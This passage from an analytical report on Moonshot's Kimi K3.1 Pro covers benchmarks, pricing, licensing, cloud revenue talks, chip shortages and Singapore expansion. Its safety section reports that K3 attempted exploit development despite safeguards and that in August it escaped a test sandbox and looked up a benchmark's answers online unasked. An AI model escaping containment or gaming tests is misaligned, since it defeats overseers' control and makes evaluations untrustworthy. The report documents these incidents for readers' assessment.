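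K3.1 Pro entered the Intelligence Index in fourth place with 55 points, 11 more than K3. K3 had not changed, but its score had dropped from 57 to 44 after Artificial Analysis started replacing the index's easier tests in September. Scores from July and October are therefore not comparable. The table shows some of the individual results behind K3.1 Pro's higher score, as reported by Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

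| Test run by Artificial Analysis | What it covers | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Agents working through a computer's command line | 13% | 67% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Tasks in business software | 58% | 73% |
| GDPval-AA | Realistic professional work | 1,534 | 1,846 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 59% | 61% |
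| CritPt | Physics reasoning | 23% | 25% |

The GDPval-AA figures are Elo ratings, which come from comparing models' work in pairs. On the usual Elo scale, K3.1 Pro's 312-point lead means graders would prefer its work to K3's about 86% of the time.

The large gains are all on tasks in which the model takes many steps and uses other programs. Scores on questions that depend more on knowledge or difficult reasoning rose by only a few points, roughly as one would expect from further training without new pretraining. The jump from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench also suggests that Moonshot trained the model on quite similar tasks. If so, customers may see smaller gains on their own work.

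Moonshot's own Terminal-Bench 4.0 score, 65.7%, is close to the independent one. The company reported 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests agents on scientific computing, it reported 38.1% for K3.1 Pro, well behind Opus 5.5 at 63.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%. A drug company or university laboratory in Singapore would have good reason to try the American models first.

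Moonshot chose the conditions for comparing Kimi with competitors' models. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the company ran Kimi at its maximum reasoning effort and took competitors' scores from public rankings, other companies' publications and its own tests. On a test of financial document analysis, it gave competitors' models zero for any run in which they looked up the reference answers online. The rule seems fair, but Moonshot applied it in a comparison that its own model won.

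Moonshot also reports that K3.1 Pro guesses less than K3. On the company's internal stress test, the share of false claims in the models' answers fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so neither figure is an everyday error rate. A bank considering K3.1 Pro should still measure errors on its own documents before relying on it.

### Its rank after the November releases

On 27 October, four days after K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index, Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version. K3.1 Pro scored 46 on it and Opus 5.5 led with 58, which widened the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader from 3 points to 12.

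The choice of tests explains part of this. Terminal-Bench Science, on which Kimi is weak, now made up 15% of the index. By Moonshot's own figures, that test alone would account for nearly four of the twelve points. The new version also dropped GDPval-AA, on which K3.1 Pro had come third. The new index may therefore understate how useful Kimi is to an insurer that wants claims summarized.

But 60% of the new index comes from tests with private questions or answers, which are much harder for a developer to train for, whether deliberately or by accident. Kimi's lower score on the new index could mean that its earlier result came partly from familiarity with public tests, but the published scores aren't enough to tell.

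The leading models then moved further ahead. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 60 by early November. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. Astra scored 5 points higher than its predecessor, which puts it at about 62, 16 points above K3.1 Pro's October score.

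EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026) gives a smaller gap of 11 to 12 points, which matches the October ranking and seems to leave out the November releases. It also reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model, on a separate index that tracks progress over time. Moonshot can reasonably describe K3.1 Pro as one of the strongest open-weight models, but by December it could no longer claim that the model was close to the best overall.

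### A price example

Suppose an insurer in Singapore uses Kimi to read claim files and write summaries. Over several months, it sends a billion input tokens and receives 100 million output tokens. We can calculate the cost for each model from its list price.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 | $10 | $3,000 |
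| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $3,000 |
| Kimi K3 | $3 | $15 | $4,500 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | $4 | $20 | $6,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $6,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $12,000 |

K3.1 Pro costs $2,000 for input and $1,000 for output. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported its price on launch day as half that of Opus 5.5. The K3 price comes from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3の知能、性能、料金の分析*. Highspeed, a version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot says runs two to three times faster, has no price advantage over Opus 5.5. The OpenAI prices date from 17 November. The Kimi and Claude prices date from October and showed no sign of a change by early December, but a buyer should check the current lists before setting a budget.

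The bill may be much lower if the insurer sends the same text repeatedly, such as a long set of instructions at the start of every request. Moonshot can store its processing of that text, which is called caching, and then charges only $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it. If 80% of the insurer's input were cached, the job would cost $1,560. Agents benefit most because they resend the history of a task at nearly every step.

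Models differ in how many tokens they use, which the table doesn't account for. K3.1 Pro writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the customer pays for this reasoning as output. It produced 150 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index tests at launch, compared with a median of 87 million for its comparison group, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A model that used the median number could be priced at about $17 per million output tokens, and its output would still cost no more than K3.1 Pro's. Customers can lower the reasoning effort to save tokens, but the answers may be worse, and the published scores mostly come from the maximum setting.

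The cost of a finished task is therefore a better comparison. K3.1 Pro averaged $2.11 per task in the October index. 송 (2026) reported in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* that Opus 5.5 cost about 2.8 times as much, so Kimi's advantage over Opus was larger per task than per token. K3.1 Pro did less well against other models, ranking 85th of 113 on cost. Failures also raise the cost of a finished task. If each attempt costs $2 and half of them fail, each success costs $4 on average, plus the wages of whoever finds the mistakes.

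OpenAI's November release, GPT-6.2 Sol, made Kimi much harder to sell on price. It has the same token prices as K3.1 Pro and scored 57 on the harder index, 11 points more. Artificial Analysis also found that only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta offered the best available score for their cost per task, so a customer could match or beat K3.1 Pro's score with a model from one of those companies without paying more. Moonshot's salesperson would do better to stress what a closed model can't offer, such as the freedom to adapt Kimi or move it to another host, within the terms of its licence.

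Some Chinese models cost much less than Kimi. Huxiu compared the combined price of a million input tokens and a million output tokens, which is $12 for K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash each cost $0.75 outside peak hours, a sixteenth as much. At those rates, the insurer's job would cost less than $750. Both models scored lower than K3.1 Pro in the October tests, but summarizing routine claims may not require the stronger model.

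Moonshot had no equivalent product in October, although Huxiu reported that the company was developing its own Flash model. Some users complained that a single job with Kimi's 3D modelling tool had used up their entire allowance. A salesperson who quotes a price per token would also need to give customers a realistic estimate of how many tokens their work will take.

### Safety tests and hacking ability

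Most outside safety testing of K3 concerns its ability to attack computer systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model together in July, shortly before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software.

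K3 was less capable than the best American models. The institutes tested it on 41 recent flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, and it scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, scored 24%. K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious result. The leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and K3 started with access to it. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access.

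These were preliminary results from a small number of tests. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) points out that the tested versions were therefore not the ones customers ordinarily use. For an ordinary user with bad intentions, K3's disadvantage may have been smaller than the scores suggest.

The security firm Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and reports, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, that the model did well on short technical tasks and was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. In August, K3 also escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and looked for a benchmark's answers online without being asked to, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking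 skills*. A company that gives a Kimi agent access to its systems should therefore limit what the agent can reach, and not rely on instructions alone.

While training K3.1 Pro, Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability kept rising with its general coding ability. It removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the ordinary programming tasks. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

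Moonshot measured the effect of the filtering by testing two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each version received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run its own code on the target. The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81.0%. Constantin reports that K3 scored 33.3% on the same test. The filtering therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase since July, and the released version was still much better at hacking than K3.

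Independent results are similar. K3.1 Pro scored 64% on Artificial Analysis' index of security tests, up from 41% for K3. Deutscher reports that it still trailed GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 by a wide margin on well-known security tests, which fits Moonshot's argument that stronger closed models were already available. There was no sign of a government assessment of K3.1 Pro by early December.

Moonshot published the weights in early November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei had announced support for running the model on its chips. Moonshot can block dangerous requests, suspend an account or add a new filter overnight on its own service, but not on copies running on other people's computers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that it is harder for the original developer to monitor use or update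 safeguards once the files have spread, and Moonshot can't recall them.

Downloaded copies still refuse what the model was trained to refuse, but further training can weaken those refusals at a small fraction of the original cost. Filtering the training data probably lasts longer because it leaves the model with less knowledge to draw out, though a skilled group with enough computing power could train some of it back in. K3.1 Pro's size offers a little protection, since few criminals own servers that can run it, but they could rent them.

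A business that buys K3.1 Pro from another host can't assume that Moonshot's filters come with it. It would need to ask which requests the host blocks, whether the host watches for misuse and who responds if an agent does something harmful. A business that runs the model itself has to handle the blocking, monitoring and response.

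## How Moonshot earns money outside China

Moonshot gives away the weights of its best models, yet it told investors that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion in August 2026. Most customers pay because they could not easily run the models themselves. According to Sacra, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, or eight typical AI servers. A law firm that could pay a few thousand dollars for help with contracts is unlikely to buy eight servers instead.

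Releasing model weights for free is also good publicity for Moonshot, and even competitors use the models. Fortune (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its own model, Inkling.

What Moonshot earns from a customer depends on who runs the model.

| How the customer gets Kimi K3 | Who pays | Who bears the computing cost | What Moonshot keeps |
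|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi subscription | The user, by the month | Moonshot | The fee, minus its costs |
| Moonshot's API | The customer, by the token | Moonshot | The token price, minus its costs |
| Large host or cloud platform | The host's customer | The host | Whatever share the two companies agree |
| Small host | The host's customer | The host | Nothing |
| The customer's own computers | Nobody pays for the model | The customer | Nothing |

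### Subscriptions and the API

In October 2026, international subscriptions cost $19, $39, $99 or $199 a month, according to Sacra. The more expensive plans allow more use and let more agent tasks run at once.

The fee is fixed, but Moonshot's costs rise every time the subscriber uses Kimi. At the API price of K3.1 Pro, $19 would buy 1.9 million output tokens. Someone who asks a few questions a day will use far less, while a programmer who leaves agents running could use it up quickly. Moonshot therefore gives each plan a quota. Apple or Google will usually take a commission if a subscriber pays through a phone app.

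API customers pay for what they use, so Moonshot's income rises with its costs. The company lowers those costs with a system called Mooncake, which splits the work of answering a request between machines and reuses text it has already processed. There is no public figure for what Moonshot spends to produce a million tokens, so its API profit margin is unknown.

Moonshot's API faces competition soon after each launch. K3 was available only from Moonshot between its debut on 16 July and the release of the weights on 27 July. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), seven companies were selling K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter by the end of that day, most of them at Moonshot's price. They may have been unable to charge less because K3 is expensive to run, or they may have expected to owe Moonshot a share. Foreign customers could now pay the same price to a company in their own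 country.

### Cloud platforms

Kimi reached the big cloud platforms well before Moonshot advertised the Singapore job. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began selling Kimi K2.5 in February, according to its *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026).

Moonshot may have earned nothing from those sales. According to the technology blog Interconnected, hosts could sell earlier Kimi models without a contract with Moonshot. The main condition was that very large products had to display the model's name. Amazon could have agreed to pay anyway, but there is no public sign that it did.

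K3 followed in July, this time under a licence that requires most hosts to make a deal with Moonshot. Databricks, which sells data software to businesses, runs the model on servers in the United States and plans to add other regions. Together AI (2026), an American company specializing in running open models, announced a partnership covering K3 and all of Moonshot's future open-weight models. It promised customers access from the first day. If that means the day a model launches rather than the day its weights are released, the partnership could shorten Moonshot's head start.

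TechNode (2026) reports that Fireworks AI, another specialist host, supplies the computing capacity and software that run K3 for Microsoft's customers, while Microsoft's Foundry platform handles purchasing, user accounts and billing. Microsoft, Fireworks and Moonshot may therefore share each customer's payment.

Buying from a platform can also mean accepting stricter rules than Moonshot's own. Databricks' terms for Kimi forbid customers to use the models or their output to build anything that competes with Kimi. The public K3 licence has no such ban. Databricks also calls the Kimi models "proprietary", although anyone can download them. It probably licensed K3 under a negotiated contract, which may be the source of the ban.

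Amazon can earn money from K3 without selling access to it. *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, a guide published by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, explains how a company can rent Amazon's machines and run the model on them itself. Amazon collects the rent, and Moonshot receives nothing if the company uses K3 only internally.

### What the K3 licence requires

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets anyone use, change and sell the model free of charge, subject to five conditions. The important one applies to companies that offer "Model as a Service", which means giving other people access to the model and control over its input, as an API does. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

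The revenue threshold counts all of the group's revenue, not just its sales of K3. For example, a Malaysian telephone company that takes in $500 million a year from phone contracts would need an agreement even if its new hosting service earned only $50,000 from K3. A start-up with $15 million in total revenue would not need one, even if all of that revenue came from hosting K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

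The group must have the agreement before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose", not only before it sells hosting. The telephone company would seem to need Moonshot's agreement even to put K3 into a customer-service chatbot, because it also has a hosting business.

The definition of Model as a Service excludes two kinds of company. The first makes finished products in which the model does a specific job. A company with a coding tool built on K3 could therefore sell hundreds of millions of dollars in subscriptions and owe Moonshot nothing, provided it doesn't also run a hosting business. The tool would have to display "Kimi K3" prominently once it had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The K2 licence had a similar rule.

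Companies that only pass requests to a model hosted by someone else are also exempt. OpenRouter seems to be one. Microsoft might argue that it is too, as long as Fireworks hosts the model, though that could depend on whose computers Fireworks uses.

Companies of any size can use the model internally for free, as long as they don't make the model, its abilities or its output available to outsiders. An insurer whose staff read K3's summaries of claims clearly qualifies, but it might not if it sends those summaries to claimants. Failing to qualify would matter only if the insurer also ran a hosting business or had a product large enough to trigger the naming rule. Customers of Moonshot's "certified inference partners" are also exempt, but the licence doesn't explain how a host becomes certified.

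The licence does not set a price. A large host has to ask Moonshot for terms, and Moonshot can offer different terms to different hosts or refuse.

Moonshot AI's model page lists K3.1 Pro under its own licence, "kimi-k3.1-pro". Its terms may otherwise be the same as K3's, since the K3 licence refers to K3 by name and Moonshot would have had to change at least the name. A host with a K3 agreement would still need to check whether it covers K3.1 Pro.

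### The talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google

In late August, Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, the three largest American cloud companies, and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from Kimi K3. The report, which The Jerusalem Post carried as *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, cited three unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said they were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal. The three cloud companies declined to comment, and Moonshot did not respond.

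Suppose a host sells $25 million of K3 in a year. If the 30% applied to all of it, the host would owe Moonshot $7.5 million and keep $17.5 million. If computing and staff cost the host $15 million, it would make a profit of $2.5 million, compared with $10 million if it owed Moonshot nothing. If computing cost $18 million, the host would lose money.

Moonshot would make a profit of $10 million instead of $7.5 million if it served the same customers itself at the same cost, but it would have to get the chips. Letting another company run the model leaves Moonshot's own chips free for other work.

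Moonshot's share could be up to 30%, but one of Reuters' sources said the companies had not settled how to split the revenue, who could see which data or how Moonshot would audit the number of tokens sold. Auditing matters because only the host can count the tokens. Discounts would also reduce Moonshot's income. If the host gave large customers 20% off, its sales would fall from $25 million to $20 million, and a 30% share would fall from $7.5 million to $6 million.

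The cloud companies had some bargaining power because they sell many other models and can rent machines to customers who want to run K3 themselves. But Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with smaller platforms, according to Reuters' sources. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, said in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot but did not disclose the split. Interconnected points out that the American government could block a contract more easily than a download, which is a risk for both sides.

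By early December, nobody had publicly confirmed that any of the three had agreed to share revenue. A Sacra profile updated after 13 November still described the 30% as a negotiating position. However, Amazon began offering the faster version of K3.1 Pro on Bedrock on 6 November. If the new licence resembles the old one, Amazon would have needed an agreement with Moonshot to do that. The two companies have therefore probably reached an agreement, though not necessarily at 30%.

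### Revenue in 2026

Moonshot's reported annualized revenue rose at least tenfold between March and August.

| Time in 2026 | Annualized revenue | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Over $100 million | Unnamed people cited by the Chinese news outlet Jiemian |
| April | Over $200 million | Moonshot's financial adviser |
| Mid-June | Over $300 million | Moonshot, in talks with investors |
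| August | Over $1 billion | Moonshot, in talks with investors |
| End of year | $2 billion | Target |

The March figure comes from CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch*, and Fortune attributes the $200 million to the adviser. *消息称月之暗面瞄准今年年底 20 亿美元年化收入* (杨, 2026) gives the August figure and the target, citing a Bloomberg report, and credits the jump since June to K3. No newer figure was available by early December, so it is unclear whether Moonshot was on course for its target.

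Actual sales for 2026 will be much lower than $2 billion. Annualized revenue of $1 billion means Moonshot took in about $83 million in August. If revenue grew steadily between the reported figures and reached the target in December, the total for the year would be a little over $700 million. If it stopped growing in August, the total would be about $540 million. Sacra's profile lists the company's 2026 revenue as "$1.00B", which seems to be August's revenue multiplied by 12.

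The API brings in most of Moonshot's revenue, though the exact share is uncertain. In June, Moonshot told potential investors that the API accounted for more than 70% of total revenue and was still growing, according to TMTPost's *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*. A month later the company again gave a figure of about 70%, but DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI welcomes Musk challenge as enterprise API revenue hits 70%* (2026) links it to business customers, as Huxiu did. If the figure covers only revenue from businesses, the API's share of total revenue could be much smaller. K3 also increased demand for subscriptions, so the split between API and subscription revenue may have changed since.

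Moonshot's foreign revenue overtook its Chinese revenue in February 2026, after the release of K2.5, according to Sacra. After K3 came out, more than 70% of new users were outside China. That suggests the foreign share of revenue has risen further, but not all new users pay. If foreign customers still provided at least half of revenue in August, Moonshot was earning more than $40 million a month abroad. The amount that went through Novascent is not public.

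### How far to trust the figures

Nearly all these figures came from Moonshot or people close to it, usually while the company was raising money. Bloomberg, Jiemian and others reported them separately, but none seems to have seen audited accounts. Moonshot could choose when to release a figure and which month to base it on, and August was the first full month after its most successful launch.

These figures are usually called "annual recurring revenue", which also makes the income sound steadier than it is. The term originally described subscriptions that customers had committed to for a year, but API customers can leave at any time. Some of August's income probably came from developers who were trying K3 because it was new. According to Sacra, newer models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had since overtaken K3 on benchmarks.

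The figures are still some evidence, because investors who put in hundreds of millions of dollars normally get to examine a company's books, and misleading them can lead to lawsuits. Shortages of computing capacity in March and July are also consistent with rapid growth in demand. Revenue probably rose several times over in 2026, but it is less certain that it reached exactly $1 billion. If Moonshot lists its shares, it would have to publish audited accounts, which would be better evidence. Z.ai, which is already listed in Hong Kong, reported that its API and model platform provided 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

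Moonshot's valuation rose even faster than its revenue at first. Investors valued the company at $4.3 billion in December 2025 and $20 billion in May. In July, it raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, after initially seeking $1 billion to $2 billion, according to *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). The article's title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Moonshot reportedly completed another round in October at a valuation of about $50 billion.

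Moonshot's $50 billion valuation is the price investors paid per share multiplied by all the shares, so the company doesn't have $50 billion to spend. The July valuation was well over 100 times June's annualized revenue, and the October valuation was about 50 times August's, so the shares had become cheaper relative to sales. Even if Moonshot reaches its $2 billion target, investors will have paid 25 times annualized revenue for a company whose profit or loss is not public. That price makes sense only if they expect several more years of fast growth.

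Cloud agreements alone are unlikely to bring Moonshot to its target. For a 30% share to add $1 billion to Moonshot's annualized revenue, hosts would need to sell K3 and its successors at a rate of about $3.3 billion a year. Moonshot would have to get most of the increase from its API and subscriptions, for which it needs its own computing capacity.

### Too few chips

Moonshot has had more demand than it could serve for much of 2026. After K2.5 came out, the company had little spare API capacity, and some business customers offered spending commitments and prepayments worth tens of millions of dollars to get priority, according to CnTechPost.

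K3 made the shortage worse. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on the evening of 19 July, two or three days after the launch, according to TMTPost's *ARR 3亿美元的Kimi，为什么还在追着投资人要钱？* Scientific American reports that Moonshot still planned to release the weights about a week later, which would let other companies serve some of the demand. Moonshot was selling subscriptions again by October.

Moonshot gets much of its computing capacity from other companies. *Kimi 半年三次道歉* (华卫, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that an agreement with Alibaba gives Moonshot access to a cluster of about 20,000 Nvidia chips. Moonshot has to divide its capacity among training the next model, API customers and subscribers. 华卫 argues that selling "wholesale" through cloud platforms makes more sense for the company than selling "retail" to millions of individuals, and that this may explain why subscribers' quotas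 are so tight.

Subscribers had complained about those quotas all year, and K3.1 Pro prompted more complaints in October. One user on a plan costing 199 yuan a month, about $30, asked Kimi to review the structure of a software project. The model started five additional agents and used up a five-hour allowance in just over ten minutes. Another user asked for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, a popular informal test of AI models. The drawing took an hour and 47 minutes and used 87% of the allowance.

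Two days after the launch, Moonshot apologized for slowing down the service and using up quotas unnecessarily. It gave every subscriber a one-time credit worth 25% of their monthly quota, and promised shorter answers and fewer unnecessary agents. This was its third apology in six months, by 华卫's count. Some users then found that they could not use their remaining quota, because Kimi displayed a message that it was busy and suggested waiting or upgrading.

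These are individual complaints, mostly from the Chinese service, and they don't show how often such problems occur. Other AI companies get similar complaints, and OpenAI doubled the limits on some of its plans in late October after receiving them. But a bank that depends on Kimi to answer customers would want Moonshot to guarantee that the service will be available at busy times. Moonshot can do that only by reserving chips for the bank, which leaves fewer for everyone else.

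### The influencer allegations

Within 12 hours of K3.1 Pro's launch on 23 October, foreign social media users alleged in posts that Moonshot had given them templates for promoting the model and asked them to hide the labels that mark a post as paid, according to 华卫. Franzen referred to the allegations in the headline of an article about the launch.

Paying influencers is common and usually legal, but many countries, including the United States, require people to disclose the payment. Sacra reports that Moonshot uses local-language influencers to find customers in South Korea and Brazil. The influencer allegation remains unproven. Moonshot apologized that week for slow service and wasted quotas, but no reply to the allegation seems to have been widely reported.

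The allegation gives business buyers a reason to discount enthusiastic posts about Kimi, but it doesn't affect the results of independent tests, such as those by Artificial Analysis.

### What a salesperson could add

Under the K3 licence, any sizeable cloud or telephone company in Southeast Asia needs Moonshot's agreement to sell access to K3, and the licence offers only an email address for questions. An enterprise salesperson in Singapore could find these companies, negotiate the share they owe Moonshot and check that they pay it. The word "ecosystem" in the job title would fit this work, though Moonshot has not said that the job includes it.

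Large customers may also want a contract because Moonshot supplies the free model without any warranty and accepts no liability for damage it causes. They may need help installing it too. Moonshot's engineers already help companies such as AsiaInfo Technologies and Kingsoft Cloud deploy its models, but both of these companies are Chinese.

If a customer signed a contract to spend $5 million over a year, Moonshot could rent chips with more confidence that someone would pay for them. Customers offered prepayments in March, which suggests that some would accept such terms when capacity is short.

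The salesperson would not need to sell very much to cover the cost of the job. The base salary is about $390,000 a year at the top of the advertised range. Moonshot could cover that with a 30% share of $1.3 million in sales by hosts, or with about $1 million in API sales if computing costs were 60% of the price. Bonuses, travel and support staff would increase the sales needed.

Moonshot would have to decide which kind of sale its commissions should reward. If a bank buys $1 million of Kimi directly through Moonshot's API, Moonshot records $1 million in revenue but must supply the computing. If the bank buys through Amazon instead, Moonshot might record $300,000 or less but need no chips. A commission based on revenue would encourage salespeople to sell the API even when Moonshot had no spare computing capacity.

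## Singapore as a market and a regional base

A Chinese AI company might put a salesperson in Singapore to win local customers or to sell from there across Southeast Asia and beyond. Nothing published about Moonshot's job shows which the company intended. Singapore is a small market where American companies are already well established. The region is far larger, but one employee can cover only a little of it.

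### Customers in the city

Singapore has about six million people. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes and regulates the digital industry, found that 62.5% of larger companies used AI in 2024, up from 44% the year before. Among small and medium-sized companies, the share rose from 4.2% to 14.5%, though many of those using AI had only ready-made tools. Both shares are probably much higher now.

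*Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Anthropic ranks Singapore second among 121 countries in use of its Claude models relative to population, at nearly six times the level expected for its size. But Singapore has less than 0.1% of the world's people, so it accounts for only about half a percent of Claude's use. If Moonshot earned $500 million a year abroad, roughly half of its annualized revenue in August, the same share would be worth $2.5 million. That would pay for a salesperson but not a large office. The true figure could be higher because Singapore has many big companies, which spend far more than individuals.

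Several of the most attractive potential customers already use Claude. More than 1,500 staff at GovTech, the government's technology agency, write software with it. Shopee, a large online marketplace, uses it for customer-service chatbots and coding, both of which Kimi also does. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Grab, a delivery and ride-hailing company, says a Claude sales assistant saves it about 40,000 hours a quarter, roughly the working time of 80 full-time employees. Moonshot could offer Kimi for these organizations' simpler work, as it does at DoorDash, without having to replace Claude.

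Chinese-owned businesses in Singapore may be easier for Moonshot to win as customers. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, including those in Singapore, from its frontier models. These subsidiaries still have other choices. Constantin notes that OpenAI and Google have sold advanced AI to the Singapore arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

The government is also expanding a scheme of enhanced tax deductions to cover businesses' spending on AI, according to *Latest in Singapore's AI scene that businesses should know* (2026), a summary from the country's Economic Development Board. This could make companies more willing to try Kimi, but it makes Kimi's competitors cheaper too.

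### A base for the region

Southeast Asia has nearly 700 million people. Google, the Singapore state investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain estimated that the region's online economy would pass $300 billion in sales in 2025. Most of that was shopping, travel and food delivery, so the figure is a poor guide to what companies there will pay for AI models.

Singapore matters to a regional seller mainly because large companies make decisions there. Bloomberg Intelligence counted about 4,200 regional headquarters in the city in 2023, three times as many as in Hong Kong. If an insurer's technology chief in Singapore chose one model to read claims in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, Moonshot might negotiate one contract instead of three. However, many of these headquarters belong to American companies, whose head offices may have their own rules about Chinese suppliers.

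A company can run its regional business from Singapore even when most of its customers are elsewhere. *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026) gives the example of Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects data from websites and has its Asia-Pacific headquarters in the city, although 60% of its Asian customers are in China and India. Its chief revenue officer, Gunja Gargeshwari, said that all the AI companies he worked with from China, Korea and Japan used Singapore as a hub. He also said that researchers at some of his Chinese customers could not leave China without telling the government, so those customers needed local employees.

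A small office in Singapore can grow into a regional base. Plaud, a San Francisco company that makes AI note-takers, hired its first employee there in 2025 and had close to 100 by June 2026. By September it was running its business in twelve Asia-Pacific markets from the city, according to *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October* (Ang, 2026). But Plaud was building an engineering team, which takes many more people than selling a model developed in Beijing.

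Language is an obstacle in much of the region. At a conference in July 2025, Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, said that models trained mainly on Western and English text would have difficulty in Southeast Asia, as Fortune (2025) reported. Kimi's Chinese origin does not solve this problem, and a bank in Jakarta would still need to test how well it handles customers who mix Indonesian, Javanese and English in one message.

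### The American head start

OpenAI began hiring in Singapore in October 2024, two years before Moonshot advertised its job there. OpenAI planned to use the office to work with customers, partners and governments across the region, according to The Star's *OpenAI starts hiring in Singapore for second Asia office*. In May 2026 it signed an agreement with the Singapore government and committed more than S$300 million (about US$235 million). OpenAI (2026) says it will create over 200 technical jobs in Singapore "over the next few years" and open its first Applied AI Lab outside the United States.

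Many of those employees will be forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a customer's business and adapt the model to its systems. At a hospital, for example, an engineer might connect a model to the appointment records and find out why it books patients into the wrong clinic. Moonshot has just over 300 employees, so it could not match a team of 200 engineers in one foreign city. In August, The Business Times reported that OpenAI was in talks to lease 100,000 square feet of offices, enough for perhaps 1,000 people.

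Google has been in Singapore much longer and already used the city as its Asian hub. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced a research lab there in November 2025, after its Asia-Pacific team had more than doubled in a year, according to its press release. In May 2026, Google and the government signed an agreement on health research, workforce training and security that builds on one from 2022, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Google and Singapore Expand Partnership to Accelerate AI Impact*.

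Anthropic also first drew notice in Singapore through job advertisements. It had four openings there on 4 June 2026, according to Asia News Network's *Anthropic looks to set up shop in Singapore* (2026). It opened its office on 14 October, six days before the date on Moonshot's posting. By then it was advertising 12 jobs and had signed its own agreement with the government on testing models and adopting AI responsibly. It declined to say how many people it planned to employ.

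A few vacancies can become an office within about four months, as Anthropic's did. But Anthropic's first openings included a head of accounting for the whole Asia-Pacific region, a job that makes sense only for a company planning a substantial operation. It also recruited an experienced regional manager, Dale Finlay, who had led OpenAI's sales and marketing in the region for six months. A single sales job is a much weaker sign of such plans.

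Smaller American companies have also come. Cognition, which makes AI coding agents, chose Singapore as its Asia-Pacific headquarters and says its managers there will oversee Southeast Asia, Australia, India and South Korea. It bought Havana, a start-up that builds AI agents, to gain engineers and salespeople in the region. Coding is one of Kimi's main uses, so Cognition and Moonshot will probably approach some of the same customers.

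### How other Chinese developers sell abroad

Moonshot's Chinese rivals have followed different strategies. The table combines the description of those strategies in the DoNews article *在K3爆火之际，来聊聊Kimi的商业化前景* (李, 2026) with what is known about the companies' operations in Singapore.

| Company | Main way of selling abroad | Known presence in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
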